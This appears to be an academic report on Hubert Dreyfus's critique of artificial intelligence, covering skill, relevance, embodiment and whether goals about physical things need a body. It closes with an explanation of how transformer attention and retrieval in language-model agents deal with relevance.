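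The usual objection is that the expert still applies the rules, but unconsciously. Playing fast rules out slow, deliberate calculation, but not fast calculation that the player is unaware of. Masís reports in *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen* that the brothers also argued that experts tend to do something worse when they stop to think about how they do it. This suggests that conscious rules get in the way of expert performance, but unconscious ones might not. Neural networks help Dreyfus more, because if a system can learn to respond well without acquiring rules, responding well is no longer a reason to suppose that someone has them.

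Other critics doubt the first stage. *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge* points out that people may learn to play the piano, swim or play chess by watching someone good at it, without starting from rules that ignore context. Dreyfus had said that people pick up many skills by imitation or trial and error, and that he chose adult instruction because it makes the changes easy to see. The criticism counts against the five stages as a universal pattern. It doesn't support the view that experts unconsciously follow rules they once learned, because a swimmer who learned without rules has none to follow in this way. The philosopher Justin White objects that Dreyfus underrates the deliberate thought with which people refine and extend their skills. This seems right about a pianist working out a fingering, though the pianist will want to play it without thinking by the time of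 the concert.

### Searle's objection

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed this account for years. In *The Phenomenological Illusion* (2005), Searle accuses phenomenologists of supposing that whatever is missing from conscious experience doesn't exist. He compares walking to a door without thinking about it and doing so with full concentration. The two feel different, but in both cases the person is trying to get to the door and succeeds only if the intention causes the movement. Searle calls the requirements for success an intention's "conditions of satisfaction".

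Dreyfus and Searle disagreed partly because they used the word "representation" differently. For Dreyfus, a representation of a goal is something a person has in mind and aims at. Searle counted anything with conditions of satisfaction (conditions under which it succeeds) as a representation, even if no one has a picture or sentence in their head. A tennis player can succeed or fail at making a better stroke, so in Searle's sense the player represents a better stroke. Dreyfus accepted that actions have conditions of satisfaction in a minimal sense, but denied that a skilled player needs to have them in mind.

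They also disagreed about what produces the movement. Searle said that an intention does. Dreyfus said that in fluent action, people experience the situation as drawing the movement out of them, though they could stop if they chose. One test case was the way people in a lift shift to a comfortable distance from each other. Dreyfus denied that they have any intention to do so. Searle replied that they may be unaware of doing this, but that it is "clearly intentional", unlike the contractions of the gut. Both descriptions seem to fit, because the shifting isn't a reflex but nobody planned it either.

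In *Closing the Gap*, Kelly (2005) considers the conflict over conditions of satisfaction real, but finds it as much within Searle's own work as between Searle and the phenomenologists. In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle held that people who act have an experience that represents itself as causing their movement. By 2005 he held that this causal link typically isn't available to experience and that only logical analysis reveals it. He had moved closer to Dreyfus on how acting feels, but denied that the feeling settles anything.

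On that last point Searle is right. Bird's remark fits a rapid unconscious calculation as well as it fits a trained response that involves no rules. A description of experience can't reveal what the brain is doing, though it can show what a theory of skill has to explain and remove one bad reason for believing in rules, the assumption that skilled people must be following some. Gehrman and Schwenkler suggest that Dreyfus is best understood as offering an account at least as plausible as the standard one, not refuting it. The mechanism claim, that human skill does not work by applying rules to represented facts, is then a hypothesis that needs evidence from the brain, and Dreyfus looked for some.

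### Why nobody can write the background down

Dreyfus had several reasons for thinking that nobody could turn the background into facts and rules, and they are not equally strong.

One reason is that there is no end to the situations. Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, recalls Dreyfus's example of the phrase "stay near me". It may mean pressing up close when said to a child in a crowd, and standing a mile away when said to a fellow astronaut exploring the moon. A programmer could store both distances, but would then need others for hikers in fog, divers on a wreck and a nervous friend at a party. This is good evidence that a list will always be incomplete, but it doesn't show that a system must have a list.

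A deeper reason is that know-how doesn't consist of facts. People brought up in a culture know how close to stand in conversation. They have acquired a tendency to step back when someone is too near and forward when someone is too far away. A researcher could measure the average distance in centimetres, but no one could work out from that average where to stand in a noisy room, with a friend who has a cold, or when sharing a secret. Someone could write rules for these cases too, but applying them would require the same sense of what is appropriate. Dreyfus concluded that rules describe the skill from outside and can't replace it.

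His last reason is that the background works only while it stays in the background. *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge* quotes him as saying that it "must withdraw to do its job". He compared it to the light in a room, which lets people see everything else without looking at the light. If someone attends to how far away they are standing, the distance becomes another object of attention, and other things they are not attending to now guide how they see it. Masís objects that this makes the background needlessly mysterious, since Heidegger devoted much of *Being and Time* to describing how people are at home in a world. The objection is fair, because being unable to make something explicit while relying on it doesn't prevent anyone from describing it later or studying it in somebody else.

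These reasons all concern statements that a system would store and look up, about things like windows, distances and manners. They don't rule out a mathematical description of the process that gives a person a background. Dreyfus couldn't have meant them to, because he was enthusiastic about a mathematical model of the brain that was supposed to provide such a description.

### A warm classroom

In the 2007 paper, Dreyfus uses a classroom to explain why the frame problem doesn't arise for people. A teacher learns to ignore nearly everything in the room, paying attention to chalk marks on the blackboard but not to those on the desks or to dust in the corners. If the room gets too warm, the teacher feels drawn to open the windows. The teacher takes for granted that writing on the board won't affect the windows, even if the words are "open the windows", and that opening the windows won't affect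 what is on the board.

A symbolic robot's program must settle each of these matters with a frame axiom or a general assumption that things stay the same. According to Dreyfus, a teacher has no such statements to consult. People respond to a change if changes of that kind have mattered in their experience. They treat everything else as staying the same, except for things that their familiarity with the world prompts them to check. For example, after opening a window on a windy day, the teacher may put a book on a pile of papers without thinking about the desks or the clock.

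This explains how the teacher copes with an ordinary lesson in a familiar room. Dreyfus admitted that the problem returns when the context changes. If there is shouting in the corridor, the lesson may turn into an emergency, in which the width of the door matters and the chalk no longer does. He took from Merleau-Ponty the idea that other situations are already present at the edge of the current one, so a noise can draw a person from one to the next. This describes the experience of hearing the shouts well, but it doesn't explain what makes the switch happen or why it is usually the right one. Wheeler complained in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus's proposal is incomplete until someone explains how a physical system could work like this.

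### Brooks, Pengi and Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus examined three projects whose creators had tried to build or model such a system. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that kept no inner description of their surroundings. One robot had a layer of control for avoiding obstacles, another for wandering and a third for heading towards distant places, and each layer linked sensors fairly directly to motors. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot can always look again instead of updating a record. Dreyfus agreed with the slogan, but he thought the robots were more like ants than people. They responded only to the few fixed features that their sensors could detect, so Brooks had avoided the relevance problem by deciding in advance what could be relevant. The robots also didn't learn. They would treat both a chair leg and a sleeping cat as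 obstacles, and they would never learn to tell them apart, however often they bumped into them.

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, were directly influenced by Heidegger. In 1987 they presented Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi picked things out by their role in what it was doing, for instance as "the bee that is chasing me", whereas a conventional program would have given each bee a name and coordinates and then searched for a plan. Dreyfus credited Agre with noticing that people deal with equipment through its role in an activity. But the programmers had written these roles into Pengi, together with the response to each, such as a rule for kicking a block when it was in the right place. Nothing in the game could acquire a new significance, and the program did not improve with play.

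Dreyfus had higher hopes for the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley who studied smell in rabbits. Freeman recorded electrical activity across the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. When a rabbit had learned that a smell was significant, each sniff of it produced a burst of activity with a characteristic pattern. In 1991 Freeman reported that after a rabbit that could already recognise sawdust learned to recognise banana, its pattern for sawdust changed. If the brain had stored a fixed symbol for sawdust, learning to recognise banana should not have changed that symbol.

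Freeman explained the patterns with attractors, states that a system tends to settle into, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. Learning shapes these valleys. A sniff delivers only a weak and incomplete signal, but this is enough to start the activity on the slope of one valley, and the activity then settles to the bottom, so the rabbit doesn't have to compare the smell with a list of stored ones. A significant new experience slightly changes the whole landscape, including the valleys for smells the rabbit already knew.

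Dreyfus extended this picture from smelling to acting. In the 2002 paper he suggested that the brain's current state is a point in a landscape, and that movements tend to take it downhill. The slope guides the next movement without the animal representing the lowest point. To explain how the landscape gets its shape, he turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and strengthens whatever led to reward. This is his answer to the puzzle about the game of hot and cold. No part of the rabbit's brain has to represent where the goal is, because earlier successes and failures have shaped the slope. What counts as a success depends on the rabbit's needs, such as hunger, so those needs take the place of the player who calls out "hot" or "cold".

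The evidence for this extension is thin. Freeman's recordings show that patterns in the olfactory bulb change with learning, which is far from showing how someone makes a tennis stroke. A defender of representations can also argue that a valley that reliably forms in response to carrots represents carrots. Dreyfus granted that one could call it a representation in a very weak sense, since it incorporates past experience and leads to action. Sharkey has the opposite worry, that Dreyfus's openness to neural networks leaves out consciousness and reduces intelligence to electrical events.

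Dreyfus's verdicts on the three projects imply three tests for a machine, although he doesn't set them out as a list.

- **Open relevance:** can new kinds of things come to matter to what it does, or only features that a designer chose beforehand?
- **Learning from experience:** do the results of its actions change what it later responds to?
- **Change of context:** when one kind of situation turns into another, does it respond to what matters now, without anyone resetting it?

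Brooks's robots and Pengi fail all three. Freeman's model does well on learning, and it allows for a smell that meant nothing to a rabbit to become significant. It also suggests how a change of context might work, because a new kind of input could put the brain into a different landscape without the brain having to identify the situation first. This is only a suggestion, since the experiments were on rabbits learning smells in a laboratory.

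All three tests are about what a system can do, so they bear on the competence claim and not on the mechanism claim.

### Wheeler's action-oriented representations

Wheeler accepted much of this but thought Dreyfus had given up too much. In *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), he defended what he and others call action-oriented representations, which include what to do rather than describing the world neutrally. A robot might register an obstacle as something to steer left of, relative to its own heading, rather than as a box at certain coordinates, and discard that representation once it has passed. The robot then needn't search a store of facts to work out how the box affects its route.

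Dreyfus replied in the 2007 paper that even representations of this kind belong to problem solving, which people do when their coping meets an obstacle. He argued that all problem solving takes place within a familiarity with the world that involves no representations, and that anyone who tries to build that familiarity out of representations will face the relevance problem again. The robot's label "steer left" is useful while it is crossing a room, but doesn't help it notice that the box contains the thing it was sent to fetch.

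In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler answered by dividing the problem in two. Within a single context, a mechanism can deal with relevance by being sensitive to only one kind of thing. A female cricket finds a mate this way. Her ears and nerves respond to the pitch and rhythm of the male's song and hardly at all to other sounds, so she doesn't have to dismiss irrelevant noises. Wheeler held that mechanisms like this may include action-oriented representations. To explain the harder problem of moving between an open-ended range of contexts, he appealed to systems whose parts influence one another so continuously that nobody can single out one part as standing for something. He agreed that representations don't explain how these systems work.

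So Wheeler and Dreyfus ended up closer than their exchange suggests. They agreed that representations can't explain how a system moves between contexts, where the relevance problem is worst, but they still disagreed about whether fluent action within a context ever involves representations. Wheeler has the better case here, because Dreyfus's evidence is mainly that people aren't aware of any representations, and a short-lived inner state that steers a person round a chair is the sort of thing they wouldn't notice.

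### A body like ours

Even a perfect version of Freeman's model would not have satisfied Dreyfus. A system that learns may still group things by a likeness that no person would notice, as the network in the tank story did. Dreyfus names three ways in which having a human body and brain leads people to settle on roughly the same likenesses:

- The structure of the brain makes some patterns stand out from the start.
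- The body affects what a person meets, how often and in what order. Things within reach get a child's attention early, so ways of gripping become an obvious respect in which things are alike.
- People group together the actions and situations that satisfy them, and because they have similar needs, they form similar groups.

A network without a body has no front and back, no preferred way of moving and no feelings about its failures. Dreyfus thought the odds were "overwhelming" against its learning to recognize the similarities that people see. This prediction assumes that a learner has no other good way to learn these similarities. The sociologist Harry Collins has long argued that a learner can pick them up by talking with people who have the relevant skills. He pointed to Madeleine, a blind patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had never used her hands and had learned about the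 world largely from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body, with an inside and an outside, feelings, and other people to move her around. The reply is correct, but it makes the requirement for a body much weaker. If so little bodily activity is enough, most of what Madeleine understood about hammers and doors must have come through language.

In the 2007 paper, Dreyfus nevertheless argued that to learn to act intelligently in the human world, a machine running Freeman's model would also need a model of a body very much like a human one, with similar needs, desires, pleasures and pains. This is because people respond to what is significant for them, given their needs, size, ways of moving and culture. Dreyfus thought there was no real chance of anyone building such a machine. He conceded that the approach might produce machines with something like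 an animal's intelligence, since an animal also learns what is significant from its own needs. A mechanical rabbit of this kind could learn where to find whatever served as its food, but a crooked picture in a hallway would mean nothing to it.

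## The argument that goals about physical things need a bodily background

If a crooked picture would mean nothing to a mechanical rabbit, its engineers could tell it that crooked pictures are bad. Dreyfus considered this reply in the 1972 book's chapter on how human needs shape people's situations. That chapter is the main source for the goal claim, that goals about physical objects need a bodily background. It doesn't contain the whole argument, so some steps come from other philosophers and some have to be filled in.

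### Objectives and needs

One way to tell a machine what is good or bad is to give it a utility function, a list of objectives with a number for each. A picture-hanging robot might count a straight picture as 10 and a woken baby as −50. If drilling now has a one in ten chance of waking the baby, its expected value is 10 − 5 = 5, and the robot drills. If the chance is three in ten, the expected value is 10 − 15 = −5, and the robot waits.

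Dreyfus thought human concerns differ in kind from such a list. He started from a remark by Satosi Watanabe, a researcher on pattern recognition, that a man has values while a machine has objectives. Watanabe also argued that intelligence requires values. If every way of grouping things counts as a property, any two things share as many properties as any other two. A hammer, a mallet and a teacup can form eight groups, counting the empty one. Two of these include both the hammer and the mallet, and two include the hammer and the teacup. So the hammer is no more like the mallet than like the teacup until something makes some properties count for more than others.

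But Watanabe couldn't say why values are anything more than vague objectives. Dreyfus explained that a value, as Watanabe used the word, is just another property of an object, like its colour, whereas people's interests determine what they notice in the first place. He quotes Taylor's example of a man who finds himself among thugs. The man's fear consists in seeing the bulge in someone's pocket as a menace, rather than in a feeling he adds after seeing the scene neutrally.

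Dreyfus argued in 2007 that labelling a hammer with its function was useless for the same reason. In 1972 he had imagined a machine that stored the uses of things as "isolable functions", and objected that it would have to include or exclude every one of these facts in each calculation. In 1992 he made much the same objection to rules for finding the right facts, which he called "just more meaningless facts".

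Dreyfus pointed out that a list of objectives has to be specific, while a concern becomes specific only as the situation requires. A person holding a hammer would probably stop on hearing mourners at a wake on the other side of the wall, but the robot's list has no entry for a wake. This weakness of handwritten lists is another case of the relevance problem, and a trained disposition might solve it.

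Dreyfus added that a machine has to check its progress against a list of objectives at set intervals, while a person's interest in a goal guides what they notice the whole time. That was a fair description of programs in 1972, but it doesn't fit a network trained by rewards, which needn't consult any record of those rewards when it acts.

Dreyfus's most interesting point, which he took from the philosopher Samuel Todes, is that people often don't know what they need until they get it. A restless person tries one thing after another until something brings relief, and only then can they say what they lacked. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he didn't need before, and feels that he had been missing her all along. Brey gives a more everyday example. Someone who has locked their keys in the car may want to get the keys back, use the car, or just get home, and they work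 out which while looking for a solution.

Dreyfus concluded that no digital machine could simulate such needs, because it only passes through a series of determinate states. This doesn't follow, since a machine's states can be exact and still leave open what its goal is, just as an ambiguous sentence is made of definite letters. His argument about where goals come from is stronger. People can discover new needs, whereas a robot with a fixed list of needs can only serve the purposes of whoever wrote the list.

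Even so, Dreyfus doesn't say in the chapter that machines have no goals. He contrasts human goals with "machine ends or objectives", and quotes Watanabe's concession that once someone has set an objective, a machine can pursue it just as a person can. Dreyfus doubts only that having an objective is enough for intelligent behaviour.

### Caring how things turn out

The philosopher John Haugeland put the complaint more bluntly in a 1979 paper on understanding language, writing that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He was thinking partly of stories, where a reader who doesn't care what sort of person they themselves are won't really understand why a character is ashamed.

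Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, sets a similar requirement for intelligence in general. He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and accountable to the situation. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* cites his view that a system is not genuinely intelligent until it goes beyond its own representations and commits itself to the world they represent.

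Suppose an agent's notes record that a picture is up, but the picture has fallen down. If the agent relies only on its notes, it will treat the job as done. If it asks for a new photograph and corrects its notes, it does something like treating the world, rather than its notes, as the standard. Smith would not count this as enough for judgment, which he thinks also requires a stake in the outcome. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* reports his view that all living creatures have some commitment to the world, and adds that their decisions can be a matter of life or death.

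Smith's idea offers a reason, missing from Dreyfus's chapter, to think that an agent's goals might be about its own text and not about the wall. But judgment is a very high standard. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) calls Smith's conception of judgment highly idealised, and a toddler who grabs a hammer has a goal about the hammer without any dispassionate deliberation. A defender of the goal claim can drop judgment and keep only Smith's requirement that something be at stake.

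### The argument step by step

Together these ideas give the following argument.

1. To have a goal about a hammer, a system must take something as a hammer.
2. To take something as a hammer, it must be familiar with the web of use that hammers belong to, which includes nails, walls and people who want pictures on them.
3. That web is open only to a being for whom things matter.
4. Things matter only to a being that has a body with needs.
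5. A language-model agent has no such body.

It follows that the agent has no goals about hammers, and similar reasoning would apply to other physical things.

Premise 2 comes from Heidegger, and Dreyfus accepted it. Premise 3 is Dreyfus's, and Haugeland and Smith make related claims about understanding and intelligence. Dreyfus held something like premise 4 about the human world, but extending it to every possible being goes beyond what he wrote. This report adds premises 1 and 5, because Dreyfus gave no general condition for having a goal about a thing and never discussed agents of this kind.

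### Taking something as a hammer

A dog that chases a thrown hammer seems to have a goal about it, but dogs don't take things as hammers. So premise 1 is too strong. At most, the system must take the thing as something, the way the dog takes the hammer as a thing to chase. Dreyfus could accept this weaker premise, since he held that what counts as an object for people already depends on their concerns. But under it, an agent could have goals about hammers without any grasp of carpentry.

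Dreyfus's own account of skill causes more trouble for the argument. He denied that someone absorbed in leaving a room has any experience of a door, or that a tennis player needs a picture of the goal. If taking something as a hammer means having it in mind as a hammer, then a carpenter absorbed in the work doesn't do it either. Lacking such a goal would then disqualify nobody, since skilled people lack one when they work at their best.

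A defender of the argument could say that taking something as a hammer means responding to it suitably, for instance by reaching for it when there is a nail to drive and putting it down when the head is loose. The carpenter does this, but a robot might too. To exclude the robot, the defender would have to say that its responses don't count because nothing matters to it, and the whole argument would then depend on premise 3.

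It seems better to accept that people have explicit goals and ask what gives those goals their meaning. Dreyfus wrote that many of our goals are quite explicit. Wolfendale (2021) explains in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* that, in phenomenology, sentences and models can pick out objects only because they rest on a simpler kind of meaning in everyday activity. A coffee cup, for example, is one thing for us because we can reach out and grasp it. On this view, an AI agent may produce the same sentence as a carpenter, such as "hang the picture by Thursday", but it lacks the practical familiarity that gives the carpenter's sentence its meaning. This version of the claim about goals doesn't require skilled people to keep their goals in mind.

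### The web of use

Heidegger illustrated premise 2 with the direction signal on a car, which indicates a turn only because there are roads, traffic rules and other drivers who give way. In 1992 Dreyfus added an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a society where gift exchange is important, immediately giving back an identical object amounts to refusing the gift. Dreyfus concluded that knowing what a gift is can't be separated from knowing how to give one.

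This argument is convincing about tools and gifts, but less so about things nobody uses. For example, an astronomer can plan to photograph a newly discovered comet that had no place in any practice before then.

Dreyfus supports premise 3 with the relevance problem. He wrote that a Martian on earth who shared no human purposes would find sorting the relevant from the irrelevant as hopeless as a computer does. The argument relies on the failure of such systems, so it works only as long as they fail. If an agent that cares about nothing can deal competently with hammers, nails and walls, then it has access to the web without caring.

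Haugeland's and Smith's emphasis on caring suggests a reason that doesn't depend on failure. A robot that hits the wall instead of the nail has failed by its owner's standards, but not obviously by any of its own. A carpenter who misses, by contrast, may have a sore thumb or an angry customer. If having a goal means being able to fail by one's own standards, this difference is a good reason to accept premise 3.

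But the thing needn't matter much in itself. A handyman who finds a picture hideous and only wants to be paid is still trying to hang it. So a thing can matter indirectly, and the argument needs to explain how indirectly it can matter. There is also a thin sense of "goal" in which a robot has one simply because it straightens the picture whenever the picture tilts. Defining "goal" so that the thing must matter would exclude this robot only by making premise 3 true by definition.

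### Bodies and needs

The psychologist N. S. Sutherland called hunger, thirst and the other basic drives parochial, because one can imagine intelligent systems that lack them. Dreyfus replied that bodily needs, "directly or indirectly", give us our sense of the task at hand. He imagined someone waving a hand at random. The hand touches something, which satisfies a need to cope with things, and the person can then repeat what they did without knowing any geometry. This is plausible for people, but Sutherland was talking about other possible systems.

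Dreyfus also thought that human needs go well beyond hunger. Following the philosopher Blaise Pascal, he held that culture can change even instinctive needs, and he believed that Christianity had made a new kind of love possible. Such needs may depend "indirectly" on having a body, but Dreyfus doesn't show how.

It is also unclear what counts as a body. Dreyfus denied that a computer on wheels with mechanical arms would have one in the required sense. The abilities that interested him can be described without mentioning flesh. They are anticipating a thing as a whole, before its details are settled, and transferring this anticipation from one sense or limb to another. For example, someone who has learned to write with a pen can trace the same letters in sand with a foot.

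Brey asks whether Dreyfus means that a being needs a body to have intelligence or only to develop it. It is implausible that abstract thought requires a body, since people can still think abstractly after paralysis or amputation. The claim about development is more plausible, because children first use words and numbers with things they can see and handle. Goals also seem more likely to need a body for their development than for their continued existence, since someone who became paralysed yesterday can still want the picture straight.

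### Madeleine

The dispute about Madeleine concerns how much of a body is enough. She was a blind woman with cerebral palsy whom Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She felt that her hands were useless, so she couldn't read braille and learned from books that other people read to her. Yet she spoke fluently and knew a great deal.

The television series *The Machine That Changed the World* used Madeleine's case as an objection to Dreyfus. If she could get common sense from books, it seemed that a computer without a body could too. The series cut between interviews with Dreyfus and with Douglas Lenat, who ran a symbolic AI project called Cyc. Lenat's team was spending ten years writing down what everybody takes for granted, such as that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too.

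Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was not at all like a computer, since she had a body and was an expert at talking with people. He suggested that she had learned from many imagined cases rather than by building up a store of facts. One of Lenat's own examples shows what Dreyfus meant. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", readers take "it" to be the dog. If the second sentence is changed to "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", they take "it" to be the window. Dreyfus thought that readers work out which is meant by imagining how they would feel and what they could do on the other side of the glass.

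This is a good reply to Lenat, because Madeleine's success doesn't show that a store of facts would have been enough. But the reply doesn't establish that she needed her body. Dreyfus said only that bodily skills and imagination might be necessary even for learning from books. Madeleine had both a body and language, so we can't tell from her case which of them accounted for her success.

Collins thought that common sense comes from living among people who talk, so he didn't use Madeleine to defend Cyc. In *Embedded or embodied?*, his review of Dreyfus's 1992 book, he accuses Dreyfus of wrongly attributing the characteristics of a group to all its members. In *The New Orthodoxy*, Collins (2008) illustrates the difference between a group and its members with rabbits. A rabbit that has lost two legs can still father perfectly formed young while it survives. In the same way, human bodies have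 shaped human language, but a person with a very unusual body can speak it as well as anyone. They need only enough of a body to join in the conversation, perhaps a brain, a larynx and ears.

Collins and his colleagues tested this idea with conversations modelled on the Turing test, in which a judge asks questions and tries to tell an imitator from a real member of a group. Judges could not tell colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colours, from people who see colours. Collins, a sociologist who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, passed as one when others in the field questioned him.

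Collins (2007), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, quotes Dreyfus as objecting that people don't understand surgery unless they can tell thousands of different cuts apart. Collins answered that someone can learn to talk fluently about the purpose of the cuts without being able to recognise them.

In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), the philosopher Evan Selinger asked Collins how an entity without a body could become fluent in any language at all. Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but maintained that only a vestigial body was required. He wanted researchers to find out whether and how the ability to join a society declines as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus agreed that both had a point, but insisted that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

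The goal claim depends on whether a goal about a thing requires full understanding of it or only fluency. Fluency often seems to be enough. A colour-blind person who sets out to buy red paint and asks an assistant to check the tin has a goal about red paint. People can therefore have goals about things by relying on language and other people's skills, so premise 2 can't require first-hand skill with the thing. But premise 4 is unaffected, because Madeleine and the colour-blind shopper both have bodies and needs. Collins didn't attribute goals to machines on this basis either. He wrote that a machine with gyroscopes can balance a bicycle but only mimics the action, because it has no intention.

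The rest of Sacks's story bears on premise 4. He found that Madeleine could feel things with her hands and suggested that the nurses sometimes leave her food slightly out of reach. One day, hungry and impatient, she reached out, groped about and found a bagel. She was sixty and had never used her hands before. This is an excellent example for Dreyfus of a need producing a skill. But Madeleine had presumably wanted her breakfast on many earlier mornings, when she had no skill in handling food. If so, the argument should rest on her needs and not on her bodily skills.

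### Does the body have to be flesh?

Wolfendale accepts that bodies make human thought possible, but argues that theorists of embodiment tend to confuse what enables an ability with what limits it. People judge the direction of a sound with a method suited to the distance between their ears, but that doesn't mean every being that thinks about sounds must have ears that far apart.

Wolfendale's favourite example is a theorem by Stephen Smale, which implies that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing if its surface can pass through itself. Nobody could do this with a real ball, and when Smale proved the theorem, nobody could picture how to do it either. Several mathematicians eventually worked out a way together, and one of them, Bernard Morin, was blind. They could think about the same thing despite differences in their senses, and Wolfendale sees no good reason why aliens or AI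 systems couldn't join them. But the example is a convenient one, because no one has to handle a mathematical sphere, whereas goals about hammers need some connection with actual hammers.

Wolfendale distinguishes three jobs that a body does in dealings with physical things. It gives thought a physical basis, connects it causally with an environment, and provides an immediate practical hold on that environment. In people, the same flesh usually does all three, but it needn't. An experienced pool player feels the ball at the tip of the cue, and a brain could in principle operate an android from a distance. Wolfendale thinks that refusing to look beyond human experience leads to "somatic chauvinism", an inability to imagine forms of life very different from our own.

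Wolfendale's examples are persuasive against the view that goals require a biological body. They give less support to the idea that an agent that only exchanges text could have goals about physical things, because they keep the practical engagement with an environment and change only what makes it possible. They also don't show that a being could have goals if nothing were at stake for it.

Whether premise 5 is true depends on the system. Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, argues that Dreyfus wasn't criticising every possible form of AI, though Collins could point to titles and passages that suggest he was. An agent that runs on a server and sends messages doesn't get hungry and has no hands. A robot that has to reach its charger before its battery runs out has something closer to a need, though a flat battery may matter only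 to the person who has to retrieve the robot.

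## How language models select what matters without explicit rules

Dreyfus argued that only a being with concerns has access to a world of hammers and walls, and his main evidence was that machines couldn't tell what is relevant. Language models often can. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs conclude that, in a pragmatic sense of "knowing", these models seem to know which facts matter in many situations, though not in all, and they think Dreyfus's argument therefore needs revising. They were writing about GPT-3 and its early successors, and models have improved a great deal since then. Understanding how the models do this helps show which part of the argument must be dropped.

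### How a transformer weighs its context

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In a step called attention, it then updates each list using the lists for earlier tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings".

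From each token's list, the model computes three shorter lists:

- The **query** is for scoring the earlier tokens.
- The **key** is what later tokens' queries are compared with.
- The **value** is the information that the token contributes if its score is high.

To score an earlier token, the model multiplies the query and that token's key entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose it is updating the word "bent" in "The hammer struck the nail, which bent". Real queries have many entries, but this example uses two, with made-up numbers. If the query for "bent" is (2, 1) and the key for "nail" is (1, 1), the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. If the key for "hammer" is (0, 1) and the key for "the" is (0, 0), those words score 1 and 0.

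A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which here is 23.80.

| Word | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nail | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |
| hammer | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Finally, the model adds up the values in these proportions, so what "bent" receives comes mostly from "nail". The general formula is

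> Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √*d* prevents extreme scores when keys have many entries. The example leaves out this division.

A transformer repeats this in many layers. Each layer has several attention "heads", and each head computes its own queries, keys and values. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, describes each head as having its own learned criterion of relevance. In a sentence about baseball, for instance, one head might link players to their roles while another links actions to objects.

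Nobody writes these criteria down. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values so that the model predicts the next token better. The trained model then computes new attention weights for each text, without an explicit rule that nails are relevant to bending.

However, an attention weight is not a measure of relevance. The weights in a head always add up to 1, so the head must assign weight even if nothing in the text is useful to it. Models often put much of this weight on the first token, whatever it is. A token with a high weight may also have little effect, because its value is small or because later layers cancel the effect.

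### Which premise this removes

The regress of relevance depended on the premise that a system can settle what matters only by consulting a further representation, such as a frame or a rule. Attention makes this premise false of transformers. A transformer applies the same arithmetic to every pair of tokens, so it doesn't have to choose which ones to compare, although the terms "query" and "key" suggest a lookup. Given a description of a cake, candles and a man in a white shirt, each part of the description affects how the model processes the later parts, and the model doesn't have to classify the scene as a party and then fetch the rules for parties.

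In a text of 1,000 tokens, each attention head scores about 500,000 pairs. This is feasible because each comparison takes only a little arithmetic, and computer chips can do enormous numbers of them at once. The text is also finite, whereas Dennett's last robot was working through the consequences of an action, which have no obvious end. It was still listing things to ignore when the bomb went off.

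Much of what the model needs isn't in the text. If a report on a horse race mentions that the jockey's mother died yesterday, the model doesn't have to search a store of facts for one about grief and performance, because its training has already shaped how it responds to such a sentence. So nobody has to label facts about grief with the occasions when they are useful, which was the task Taylor thought hopeless.

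### Deciding what the model reads

Attention works only on the text that the surrounding software has put in the model's context. An agent that has looked after a house for two years may have thousands of messages, invoices and photographs on file. They may not all fit, and processing them at every step would be slow and expensive. Choosing which notes, files and tool results to put in the context therefore raises the relevance problem again, in much its original form.

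A common method is to search by similarity. Software turns each stored note and the current request into lists of numbers that reflect their wording and topic, then adds the notes that most closely match the request to the model's context. Suppose one note records that the baby naps at two o'clock in the room behind the hallway. A request to put up a picture on Thursday afternoon may bring back notes about drills and plasterboard but not the one about the nap, and the model can't consider a note that isn't in its context.

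The search can also find the right topic but miss the fact that decides the question. *MemFail* (2026) gives the example of Amara, who writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, a memory system retrieved a note that she writes them "only during certain visits to places". The model then answered "maybe" instead of "no".

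Agents can also run their own searches. This doesn't restart the regress, since a trained disposition produces each search command, but the agent may look in the wrong place. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) studies this problem in programming, counting a file as relevant if the agent needs to read it next, whether or not it resembles the request. For example, an error message may name one file when the fault is in another that shares hardly any words with the message. In 27 to 35 percent of 287 tasks drawn from real projects, agents never opened any of the files they needed. Qin and Xie don't claim that this is the main reason repairs fail.

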